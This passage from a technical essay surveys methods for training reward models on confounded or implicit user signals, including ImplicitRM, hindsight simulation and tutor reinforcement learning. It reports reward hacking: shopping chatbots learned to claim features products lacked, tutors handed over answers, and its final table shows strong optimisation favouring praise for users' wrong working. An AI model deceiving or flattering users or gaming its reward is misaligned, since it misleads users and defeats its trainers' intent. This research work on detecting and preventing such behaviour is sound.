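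Suppose a coin flip decides whether each person gets a step-by-step answer or a terse one, and that 70% of people understand the topic after the step-by-step answer, compared with 50% after the terse one. With either answer, 90% of those who understand solve the problem and 30% of the others do. The success rates are then 72% and 60%, and the comparison is fair because the answers were assigned at random. If the developer adjusts for understanding by comparing the two answers among people who understood, it finds a 90% success rate for both and wrongly concludes that the answers are equally good.

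The same applies to reading time, follow-up questions, regeneration and anything else the response can change. Adjusting for any of these can hide a real difference or create a false one. For example, people who ask questions after a thorough explanation may be more confused than people who ask after a terse one, so comparing only those who asked would make the thorough explanation look worse.

### Subtracting what the confounder adds

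Another approach changes the label rather than the weights. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) assumes that the outcome is the sum of the effects of the text and the confounder, plus noise. Its method, DeconfoundLM, estimates the confounder's effect, subtracts it from the outcome, and trains the reward model on the remainder.

Scores on a question-and-answer site need some correction because training on them can reward features that coincide with high traffic but don't improve the answers. Answers posted to Academia Stack Exchange on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added the greeting "Happy Monday!" to the Monday answers and trained a model with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers. Although the greeting did not improve the answers, the DPO model used the word "Happy" in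 21.2% of its own answers, compared with 13.7% for a model that only imitated the data.

Loghmani tested the correction on simulated sports headlines, defining a headline's quality as how positive it sounded. The outcome was quality plus a tenth of the topic's popularity, plus noise. In one version, popularity depended only on which teams the headline named. In the other, it also fell as headlines became more positive, as it might if bad news attracts more readers. The starting model's headlines had an average quality of 0.450.

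| How the reward model handled popularity | Popularity unrelated to quality | Popularity falls with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Read it as part of the text | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Got it as a separate number | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| Trained after subtracting its effect | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| Trained on true quality plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The right-hand column is hard because the confounder, topic popularity, almost exactly cancels the effect of quality. A headline that is one point more positive gains one point directly, but its topic is 10.5 points less popular, so it loses 1.05 points. Giving the reward model the topic's popularity as an input helped little. Subtracting the effect of popularity helped, though the simulated outcomes had exactly the additive form that this method assumes.

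DeconfoundLM estimated popularity's effect using an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the confounder but has no other connection with the outcome. Such a variable is hard to find for users' knowledge. Attending a school that happened to teach compound interest last term might be one, unless that school's pupils are also better at mathematics in general.

The result also depends on how the developer estimates the effect of expertise in the compound interest log. Experts' success rate is 60 points higher than novices' with the terse answer and 42 points higher with the step-by-step one, an average of 51. Subtracting 0.51 from every expert's outcome leaves averages of 37% for the terse answer and 48% for the step-by-step one, which is the correct 11-point gap. But if the developer compares all experts with all novices, the difference is only 44 points, because most novices got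 the better answer, and subtracting that leaves a gap of 7 points. Even the correct version gives everyone the same 11-point benefit, although novices gain 20 points and experts 2.

Loghmani also compared how useful logs and experiments are as training data. Upworthy, a news site, had tested different headlines for the same story on random groups of readers. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons scored 0.82 at ranking new pairs of headlines, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When trained instead on one random headline from each test, as if the site had never compared them, it scored 0.74. Part of the drop is due to having less data, since this version saw about a quarter as many headlines.

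The model trained on single headlines did best with a penalty on large weights of 50,000, much stronger than the 18,000 selected using its own validation data. The validation headlines came from the same busy and quiet months as the training headlines, so a model that had learned the differences between those months looked accurate. A developer with only a little randomised data should therefore probably reserve it for choosing settings like this one.

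### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

If the log contains no usable measure of knowledge, the developer can at least use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how much difference knowledge would have to make to explain the terse answer's lead. Suppose some unrecorded characteristic raises the success rate by $\gamma$ whichever answer people get, and the share of people with it is $\delta$ higher among those who got the terse answer. The terse answer's measured lead is then too large by $\gamma\delta$.

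The raw lead of one answer over the other is 19.6 points. In Al-Maskari and Sanderson's experiment, students who already knew the answer did about 28 points better than those who had no idea. If prior knowledge made the same difference here, the share of knowledgeable users would have to differ by about 70 percentage points between the two answers to explain the whole lead. A developer may find this implausible for an assistant that chooses between the answers at random, and quite plausible for one that reads user profiles.

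If we assume nothing about the hidden characteristic, we can only put wide bounds on each answer's success rate. Half of the 2,000 users got the terse answer, and 780 of those 1,000 succeeded. If the other 1,000 had got it too, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so its true success rate across all users is between 39% and 89%. For the step-by-step answer, the range is 29% to 79%. Bounds like these are always correct, but here they overlap, so they don't show which answer is better. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes both sensitivity analysis and bounds as topics for further research on preference data.

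### A term for each user's ability

If the same people appear in the log many times, the developer can estimate how able each of them is instead of looking for signs of it. Educational testing has long done this with *item response theory*, which models the chance of a correct answer from the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. With an assistant involved, the model needs one more term. For user $i$, response $y$ and task $j$,

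$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})}=\theta_i+b_y-d_j,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the user's ability, $b_y$ is the response's effect and $d_j$ is the task's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time without help, and 73% of the time with a response whose effect is 1.

The model can't separate a user's ability from the response's effect if each user appears only once. Raising the effect of the terse answer by 1 and lowering the ability of everyone who received it by 1 would leave every prediction the same. To separate them, at least some users must have outcomes with both kinds of answer, or with and without help. The tasks must also overlap, so that the effect of a hard problem isn't attributed to a bad explanation.

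Most users leave only a few outcomes, so estimates of their ability are poor. A user who has succeeded every time would get an infinite estimate. The usual remedy is to assume that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. But if the model uses the same bell curve for users who got terse answers and users who got step-by-step ones, it leaves part of the confounding between ability and answer style uncorrected.

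There is a neat way to avoid estimating ability at all. Take users who tried two equally difficult tasks, one after response $A$ and one after response $B$, and keep only those who succeeded exactly once. The probability that the success came after $A$ is

$$\frac{e^{\theta+b_A}}{e^{\theta+b_A}+e^{\theta+b_B}}=\sigma(b_A-b_B).$$

The ability $\theta$ cancels, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula used for preference pairs. If 60 people succeeded only after the step-by-step answer and 40 only after the terse one, the step-by-step answer's effect is larger by about 0.41. Users who succeed both times or fail both times don't affect this estimate. Outcome labels can therefore make good preference pairs when both outcomes come from the same person, but that person's ability has to stay the same between the tasks, and carry-over from a good explanation would change it.

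Even this model is too simple for the compound interest example. The step-by-step answer is better than the terse one by 0.25 in log-odds for experts and 0.85 for novices, so no single $b_y$ fits both. The developer would need to estimate a separate effect for each level of ability, which would take more data.

Estimating one ability per person may not be enough either. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) finds that the ability to solve problems with an AI is separable from the ability to solve them alone, and that both contribute substantially to joint performance. The AI partly replaced people's own problem-solving skill, but added to their skill at working with it. People who were better at reasoning about what others know and want got better responses from the AI, but those who were only better at solving the problems did not. A pre-test that people take alone would miss the skill of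 working with an AI, which affects both the AI's response and the joint result.

Differences between people also distort pooled ratings. Suppose 70% of users prefer response $A$ by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale and 30% prefer $B$ by three points. On average $B$ is better by 0.2 points, but $A$ wins about 53% of the comparisons, because people with a very strong preference choose their favourite only slightly more often than people with a strong one. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices alone can't reveal the average preference of such a group, and proves that adding response times can, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The intuition is that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Reading speed and familiarity with the topic also affect response times, so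 real logs would need careful modelling.

### Correcting for people who don't react

All of these methods assume that the log records each user's outcome. With implicit signals such as copying, the outcome is often missing, because satisfied users may do nothing that gets logged. The relevant propensity here is the probability that a response leads to a recorded action, rather than the probability that a user is shown the response.

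The method for correcting this comes from search engines, where people mostly click results near the top, partly because they never look at the rest. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) assumes that users click a result if they look at it and find it relevant. It weights each click by one divided by the probability that users look at that position, so a click on a result that one user in ten looks at counts ten times. The training objective, the sum of the ranks of the relevant results, uses only the clicked results, so the developer doesn't have to decide what an unclicked result means.

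Researchers measured how often people look at each position by randomly swapping the top result with a lower one. If the same result gets a quarter as many clicks in fifth place as in first, people look at fifth place a quarter as often. On a live search engine for scientific articles, the researchers collected data from these swaps for a week, then trained a new ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks. It significantly beat the ranking the site's developers had tuned by hand.

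In simulations where a third of the clicks were mistakes, the weighted method approached the accuracy of a system trained on complete, correct labels as the number of clicks grew. Ordinary training on the same clicks stopped improving early. It did better with few clicks, however, because large weights make the weighted method's results noisy on small datasets. Joachims and colleagues also tested the method with wrong propensities. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the results much worse.

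A developer who knew that 30% of satisfied users copy a response could make the same correction for an assistant. If 24% of users copied it, then $0.24/0.3=80\%$ were satisfied. But the developer can't measure that 30% by swapping positions, because an assistant's response has none, and people copy some kinds of response much more readily than others.

### ImplicitRM

In the work on clicks and copies, Wang and colleagues try to learn the propensity to copy and users' satisfaction from the same log. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that

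$$\text{observed action}=\text{preference}\times\text{propensity to act},$$

where both factors are 0 or 1 for any one user. This puts every response into one of four groups, only one of which the developer can recognise. Suppose the model currently predicts that a user is satisfied with probability $p=0.8$ and inclined to copy with probability $t=0.3$.

| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to act | Copy in the log | Share of uncopied responses |
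|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, active | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Positive, passive | Yes | No | No | $p(1-t)/(1-pt)$ = 74% |
| Negative, active | No | Yes | No | $t(1-p)/(1-pt)$ = 8% |
| Negative, passive | No | No | No | $(1-p)(1-t)/(1-pt)$ = 18% |

Two small networks on top of a frozen language model predict $p$ and $t$ from the text of the prompt and response. For each batch of examples, ImplicitRM computes the group probabilities from the networks' latest predictions and holds them fixed while it updates both networks. It updates the preference network as if each uncopied response were 74% satisfying and 26% unsatisfying, and updates the propensity network in the same way.

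Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with a naive model that treats every uncopied response as bad. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions account for. On HelpSteer, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings, ImplicitRM raised $R^2$ from 0.118 to 0.311, and the best of the 14 other methods reached 0.279. On UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, ImplicitRM raised it from 0.146 to 0.521, and the best other method reached 0.475. Policies trained with the ImplicitRM reward model on a safety dataset also gave safer answers. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.926, compared with 0.838 with the naive reward model and 0.906 with the best other method.

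However, Wang and colleagues simulated actions such as copying in these experiments. They converted explicit ratings into good and bad labels and set the probability of an action to $0.5^{1-Y^*}$, where $Y^*$ is the true label, so it was 1 for a good response and 0.5 for a bad one. They then hid or restored positive labels at random to control the share available to the model.

This makes the test easier than a real log in an important way, because all good responses have the same chance of a visible label, whether they answer a factual question or give advice about a quarrel. But ImplicitRM was designed to solve the problem of unequal chances. The simulation also conflicts with the paper's derivation, which assumes that preference and propensity are independent once the text is known.

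Equal chances also exaggerate ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive model in $R^2$. If 30% of satisfied users copy every kind of response, the naive model's predictions are about 30% of the right values. This gives a poor $R^2$, but the responses are still in the right order, and the developer could get the same policy by lowering $\beta$ in proportion. The safety results suggest that ImplicitRM improved more than the scale of the predictions, though they can't show how it would handle real differences in people's habits.

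A deeper difficulty is that the log shows only the product $pt$, so many pairs of values fit the same copy rate, and the alternating updates can't choose between them. Averaged over copied and uncopied responses, the target for the preference network is

$$pt\cdot 1+(1-pt)\cdot\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}=pt+p(1-t)=p,$$

which is the prediction it started with. Once the product matches the copy rate, the updates have no reason to move, however wrong the two factors are. The equations are also symmetrical, so swapping the two networks would change nothing. Whatever separates preference from propensity has to come from somewhere else, such as the networks' starting values or limits on what they can learn from the text.

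The frozen language model probably contributed to the results in the main experiments, because it was a reward model that had already learned to tell good responses from bad ones. But it doesn't fully explain them, since ImplicitRM also beat the naive model when built on ordinary Qwen and Llama models. On the safety dataset, for example, it raised $R^2$ from 0.479 to 0.755 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

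Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. To estimate them correctly, the developer would need to know how likely users are to be satisfied with each response, which is what the reward model is meant to estimate. Asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied would provide that information, as the swapped results did for search, if enough of them replied.

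Finally, ImplicitRM has no variable for the user. Its input is the prompt and the response, so it estimates how satisfied the people who got that response were. If satisfaction in the compound interest log followed the success rates, a perfect version of ImplicitRM would return 78% for the terse answer and 58% for the step-by-step one. It would correct for users who didn't press copy, but not for the effect of prior knowledge.

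Newer causal reward models also focus on other errors. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues correct for users who give the wrong feedback by mistake and for users who react mainly to responses they feel strongly about. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents a different method, also called CausalRM, meant to stop reward models from favouring long or flattering answers. Lu, Yang and colleagues have the same aim in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer, and use the reconstruction error to steer the reward model towards what the user asked for. Both explanations of compound interest answer the question, so the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal that most of the people who got the terse one already knew the subject.

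## Can a model be trained on what users later achieve or understand?

The corrections above require a log of outcomes, but most outcomes can't be logged because the user succeeds or fails after the conversation ends. Researchers have mainly dealt with this by simulating what happens next. A language model plays a shopper who finds out what the new television can do, or a student who has to solve another problem, and the researchers train the assistant on the result.

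### Judging advice by its consequences

A rating depends partly on the user's forecast of a response's benefit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, add that the assistant can influence the forecast. An adviser who exaggerates makes customers expect more, and a rating given before they find out rewards the exaggeration. (*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues, from findings in psychology, that people's preferences already reflect what they expect to happen.)

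Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they do next, and let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit they get if the world is in state $s$. Slightly simplified, the two ways of valuing the conversation are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

The first averages over what the user believes, $b$, which depends on what the assistant told them. The second averages over the beliefs of a simulator, $P_W$, which is not given the conversation.

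Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for the cheapest one doesn't give its resolution. Three in ten such televisions have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the assistant claims that the television has 8K, the customer is 95% sure of it and buys. The purchase is then worth 0.9 by the customer's estimate (the foresight value), but −0.4 on average once the resolution is known (the hindsight value). If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the admission on immediate feedback but lower in hindsight.

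Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of an assistant's advice, because real ones would be slow to collect and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A language model then generates a plausible outcome, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing it.

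The researchers tested this in simulated shops. Each customer had one essential requirement and was offered three options whose features only the chatbot could see. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Each customer visited two shops and chose the one that had served it better. In one version of the data, the customer chose between the shops right after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 such comparisons.

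A simulated customer's actual benefit was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought something unsuitable. If they bought something suitable, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with customer satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback and training method | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
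|---|---|---|
| Immediate, reinforcement learning | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, reinforcement learning | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have been better off buying nothing. The model trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim features that the products lacked, and its customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Simulated restaurant and course advisers showed the same pattern.

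Training in the shop also affected results on a separate set of hallucination tests. A Llama 3 model averaged 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training on hindsight feedback.

The researchers then tested two of the trained models on 200 people recruited online. Each person had one shopping task, such as finding a television with 8K resolution, and chose what to ask a chatbot. Participants rated the service. Those who bought an item then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item.

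| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

Customer ratings collected at the end of the chat would have shown a company no real difference between these chatbots. Ratings given before the outcome correlated significantly with benefit for the hindsight model but not for the other, so the ratings were informative only when the chatbot was fairly truthful.

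The study is good evidence that simulated outcomes can train a model to help real people, although participants didn't spend their own money. It also used only ten shopping tasks and chatbot replies written in advance.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator does limited harm, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. The average benefit with reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

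Hiding the conversation from the simulator removes the reward for giving users false hopes, but it doesn't help when the simulator and the assistant make the same mistake. If the same model plays both roles and wrongly treats a home remedy as a cure for an infection, the simulated patient recovers and the assistant is rewarded. The shop was an easy case because a product table shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but there is no such reference for how a letter to an estranged brother will turn out.

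The simulator also has to reveal enough for the evaluator to judge the chatbot's advice. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the expensive one. The customer bought it and found that it met the requirement. The researchers' formula valued the purchase at 0.81 instead of 1, but the simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper dishwasher, so the evaluator had no basis for criticizing the advice.

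How far ahead the simulation must run depends on the advice. Suppose each later step brings a benefit between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the step before. A bound proved by Liang and colleagues then implies that an evaluator who sees the first 20 steps can misjudge the difference between two responses by at most about 1.1 points, and one who sees 40 steps by at most about 0.13. The proof assumes that the simulated steps match what would really have happened.

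This training also needs a person or a simulation to play the user. In a check on ten tasks, each judged by 30 people, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and choosing between two shops is much easier to imitate than learning mathematics.

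### Rewarding the student's next answer

For a tutor, the outcome is what the student can do after the help. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used the most immediate outcome, whether the student's next answer is correct. They collected four candidate messages for the tutor's next turn in dialogues about mathematics problems, one written by a person and three by language models. A separate model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each message, and GPT-4o rated each message's teaching quality.

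Each message's score was the average of its predicted chance and its quality rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Two messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 became a preference pair. After DPO on 9,662 such pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote messages with an average predicted chance of 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. Its quality rating was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

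In one example, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has to find the profit on 50 dozen but forgets to subtract the cost. The predicted chance that the student would answer correctly was 33% when the human tutor told the student to try again, 59% when GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen and asked for the total, and 84% when the trained model asked what 50 divided by 2 is. Smaller steps may well suit a student who is stuck. But a tutor can always raise this reward by asking something easier, whether or not the student learns anything, and only the quality rating limits this.

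The outcome was also a prediction about simulated students, played by GPT-3.5. The predictor's AUC was 0.76, meaning that it gave a correctly answered turn a higher chance of success than an incorrectly answered one 76% of the time. Two university students ranked the messages by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. On average, they ranked the trained model's messages highest, but their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 0 is chance) or with the predictor's (0.08). Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the study's most significant limitation.

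Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured the outcome after the dialogue ended. Their tutor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model later known as TutorRL, discussed a problem with a simulated student for up to 16 turns. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tried the same problem several times with the whole dialogue in its context. The tutor's reward was the student's solve rate, so the easiest way to earn a high reward was to state the answer.

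The researchers therefore had another model judge whether the tutor had given the solution away or taught badly in some other way, and subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ if it had:

$$\text{reward}=\text{solve rate after the dialogue}-\lambda\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{a judge objects}\}.$$

| | Rise in the student's solve rate, points | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% |
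| $\lambda=0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda=1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty for giving away the answer, the tutor looks most effective but teaches least. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, giving away the answer still increases the reward if it raises the solve rate by more than 50 percentage points. At $\lambda=1$ or above, it should never increase the reward, because the solve rate can't exceed 1, but the tutor at $\lambda=1$ still gave away the answer in 18% of dialogues. The training judge may have missed some of these cases, since a different, larger model counted them afterwards.

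A developer can't determine from these numbers which $\lambda$ is best for learning, because a lower solve rate on the tutored problem could mean that the student learned less or only that it copied less.

### EDUARDO

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changes the test so that copying the tutor's answer no longer helps. Its method, EDUARDO, again uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the student. The model's weights are frozen, so it retains nothing between dialogues. It isn't prompted to act confused, so its mistakes are real, though they may not be the ones children make.

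Training begins with a pair of problems that share a method but have different answers. In one pair, the original problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variant, which asks about 34,034, and checked it by solving it without seeing the intended answer. The dataset has 8,671 such pairs. Before any tutoring, the student tries the variant 16 times. In this example, it succeeded three times, a prior solve rate of about 19%. The researchers discard variants that the student already solves more than 75% of the time, because they leave too little room to improve.

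The tutor and the student then discuss the original problem. The tutor doesn't see the correct answer or the student's solve rate, so it has to work out the answer itself and infer the solve rate from what the student writes. Afterwards, the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so that the student can use only what it wrote itself. The student gets this transcript and tries the variant another 16 times.

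The reward is the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves. If the student now succeeds nine times out of 16, it has gained 37.5 of the 81 percentage points available, and the reward is 0.46. If its solve rate falls, the reward is the change in solve rate without normalisation, so a small drop by a strong student brings only a small penalty. A positive reward shrinks if the tutor's writing or reasoning is too long.

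Before the reward is set, a judge model checks whether everything the tutor told the student was correct and whether the tutor avoided giving away the solution, voting three times on each question. Naming the method before the student has tried anything counts as giving away the solution, even if the tutor phrases it as a question. If most votes on either question indicate a violation, the reward is −0.2, however much the student improved.

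The researchers trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full method and others with one part of the method removed. The table's last column shows how often a separate model, built to score teaching quality, rated the tutor's message higher than the one a human teacher had written at the same point in a recorded dialogue.

| | Normalised gain on the variant | Handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
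|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

(The 13% is unreliable, because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty.)

Without the gates, the tutor gave the solution twice as often, and the measured gain hardly changed. If the student restates the tutor's explanation in its own message, hiding the tutor's words doesn't remove the explanation. Macina and colleagues found that this student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the answer or copies it. Training only changes behaviour that affects the reward, so it didn't discourage the tutor from giving the solution when that led to the same reward.

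In the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students whose assistant readily gave answers did worse on the later exam, probably because they missed out on practice. The simulated student is a frozen model that doesn't learn from practice, so the penalty for doing the student's work has to come from the gates.

The measured gain has other weaknesses as a measure of tutoring. Every competent tutor the researchers tested scored between 0.19 and 0.29, but two that gave away the solution in more than 80% of dialogues still scored 0.13 and 0.14. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.10 even though 70% of its messages were empty. The student evidently improves somewhat by making its own attempts, whatever the tutor does, and a control with no tutor would show how much.

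Macina and colleagues therefore rely on outside benchmarks for their claims about teaching. EDUARDO, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 0.79 on MathTutorBench, a test of teaching skills, against 0.80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On TutorMoments, which continues real tutoring conversations with a different simulated student, EDUARDO scored 0.96 for giving the right amount of support, compared with 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8, and its hidden reasoning was less than half as long. It scored 0.44 for pushing students to reason rigorously, second to Claude's 0.48. When the researchers put the scoring rules in the prompt, however, Claude's score for rigour rose to 0.92 and EDUARDO's only to 0.67, so good instructions helped a strong general model more than this training helped a smaller one.

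Training the 27-billion-parameter tutor raised the share of its messages preferred to a human teacher's from 82% to 89% on one set of dialogues but lowered it from 84% to 82% on another. The tutor gave solutions in 9% of dialogues both before and after training.

Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of the model's teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%, while explanations fell from 19% to 4%. Justification is not a criterion in either the reward or the gates. Asking for it probably helps because the student then writes down reasoning that is still visible in the test.

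The tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, with the share of that move falling to 0.0%. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage without it, but the benefit emerges over several problems. Each of EDUARDO's dialogues covers one problem and the test follows immediately, so a move that helps only later uses up turns without raising the reward. Longer episodes with several problems might bring the move back, but each reward would then take longer to compute and would depend on more of the tutor's choices.

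### Simulated students and real ones

The simulated student in EDUARDO's dialogues is also unusually cooperative. It is told that a test is coming and that it should collaborate with the more experienced teacher. A tired teenager may instead switch to another chatbot after a fourth guiding question in a row.

*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) compared real students with a language model prompted to act as a student, with GPT-4 as the tutor for both. The simulated student wrote 66 words per message, while the real students wrote about 26, and it asked more than four times as many questions. Fine-tuning the simulator on records of real tutoring sessions brought both numbers closer to those of real students, but that doesn't mean the simulator also learns like a student.

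In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to simulate individual learners. They first train a model on many learners' records, then specialise a copy to each of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They score each simulator on fidelity (how well it reproduces that person's answers) and responsiveness (how often it gives the corrected answer after a tutor's explanation). In chess, their simulators scored 0.51 for fidelity and 0.91 for responsiveness, compared with 0.23 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 acting as the player.

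The fidelity score compares the simulator's moves with the person's real moves. The responsiveness score compares them with moves recommended by a chess engine, using explanations written by a language model, so it doesn't test whether the person would have taken the same advice. A simulator that accepts good advice 91% of the time may accept it much more often than the person it imitates. Yang and colleagues later used a simulator as the reward for training a chess tutor, and expert raters found it more accurate and more personal than a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. The raters judged only the tutor's explanations, and whether anyone's chess improved is still unknown.

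Replacing the simulated students with people would be slow. A typical EDUARDO run has 100 updates of 256 dialogues each, or 25,600 dialogues and about 410,000 attempts at the test, and takes 10 to 12 hours. The shoppers in the RLHS study earned about $13.47 an hour. At that rate, 25,600 half-hour lessons would cost about $170,000, which a large developer could afford. But each update needs dialogues with a recent version of the tutor, so the developer would have to wait for test results before each new round of lessons. If students took the test the next day, 100 updates would take over three months. If they took it a week later, the updates would take almost two years, and by then the developer would have replaced the underlying model several times. Making fewer, larger updates would help, as would training on a fixed set of dialogues, though those dialogues would come from an older version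 of the tutor.

A longer delay also makes it harder to tell which response contributed to the outcome. Even within one simulated dialogue, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give all the tutor's messages the same share of the reward, so a poor question in a successful lesson becomes more likely along with the good ones. These errors average out over many dialogues. Over a term, however, lessons, homework, friends and hundreds of other responses also affect what a student learns.

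The two explanations of compound interest have success rates of 60% and 71% the next day. A developer needs about 290 people per explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the difference shrinks to one percentage point by the final exam, the developer needs about 37,500 per explanation. Even if people are assigned to explanations at random, so that the comparison is unbiased, the label can still be too noisy to train on.

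A model can instead be trained on an early measure that predicts the later outcome, such as a quiz the same day. But what improves the early measure can worsen the later outcome, as happened with the calculus exam at the Air Force Academy.

Real students can also drop out, unlike the simulated students in these experiments. If the weakest leave before the test, the tutor looks better than it is. The developer can treat missing results as failures, but then the label partly measures who had time to come back.

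Nobody appears to have published a training run that rewarded a language model for what real learners could do later. *TeachLM* had suitable data, with over 100,000 hours of tutoring on projects that mostly ended in a paper, a podcast or other finished work. But Perczel and colleagues trained their model to imitate the tutors and did not use the students' results as a reward.

The closest case is an experiment in a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all the students the same chatbot and randomly assigned them either a fixed sequence of practice problems or one chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling. It then simulated many sequences of problems, picked the one with the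 best predicted performance, and assigned its first problem, at one of four difficulty levels. After each problem, it revised its estimates using a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts the student had made and what they had asked the chatbot.

After five months, students took a written exam in person without AI. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The course enrolled 1,047 students, and the analysis covers 770, excluding dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some whose programme wasn't comparable. Exclusions were similar in the two groups, so they probably don't explain the result.

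Chung and colleagues used data from a pilot the previous summer to set how fast the algorithm expected students to improve, so real learners' progress did shape this system. But the algorithm chose the problems and did not influence how the chatbot explained them. The exam results came too late to train the system and were used to evaluate it once it was finished.

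## What do models learn to exploit when these signals are optimised?

A label that accurately predicts whether logged responses helped users can still be a bad training target. The log contains the old model's responses, but training favours whichever responses score highest, and those may have been too rare in the log to affect the correlation between the label and help. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns more reward without giving the help the reward was meant to measure.

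Suppose people ask an assistant about a compound interest problem they have tried, and the assistant gives one of three kinds of answer. The table shows the effect of training at two strengths, calculated with the formula for the optimum from the first section.

| | Muddled explanation | Clear explanation | Praise for the user's wrong working | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | – |
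| Users who then solve the problem | 30% | 70% | 0% | – |
| Share of answers before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| Share at $\beta=0.5$ | 11.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 62% |
| Share at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 17% |

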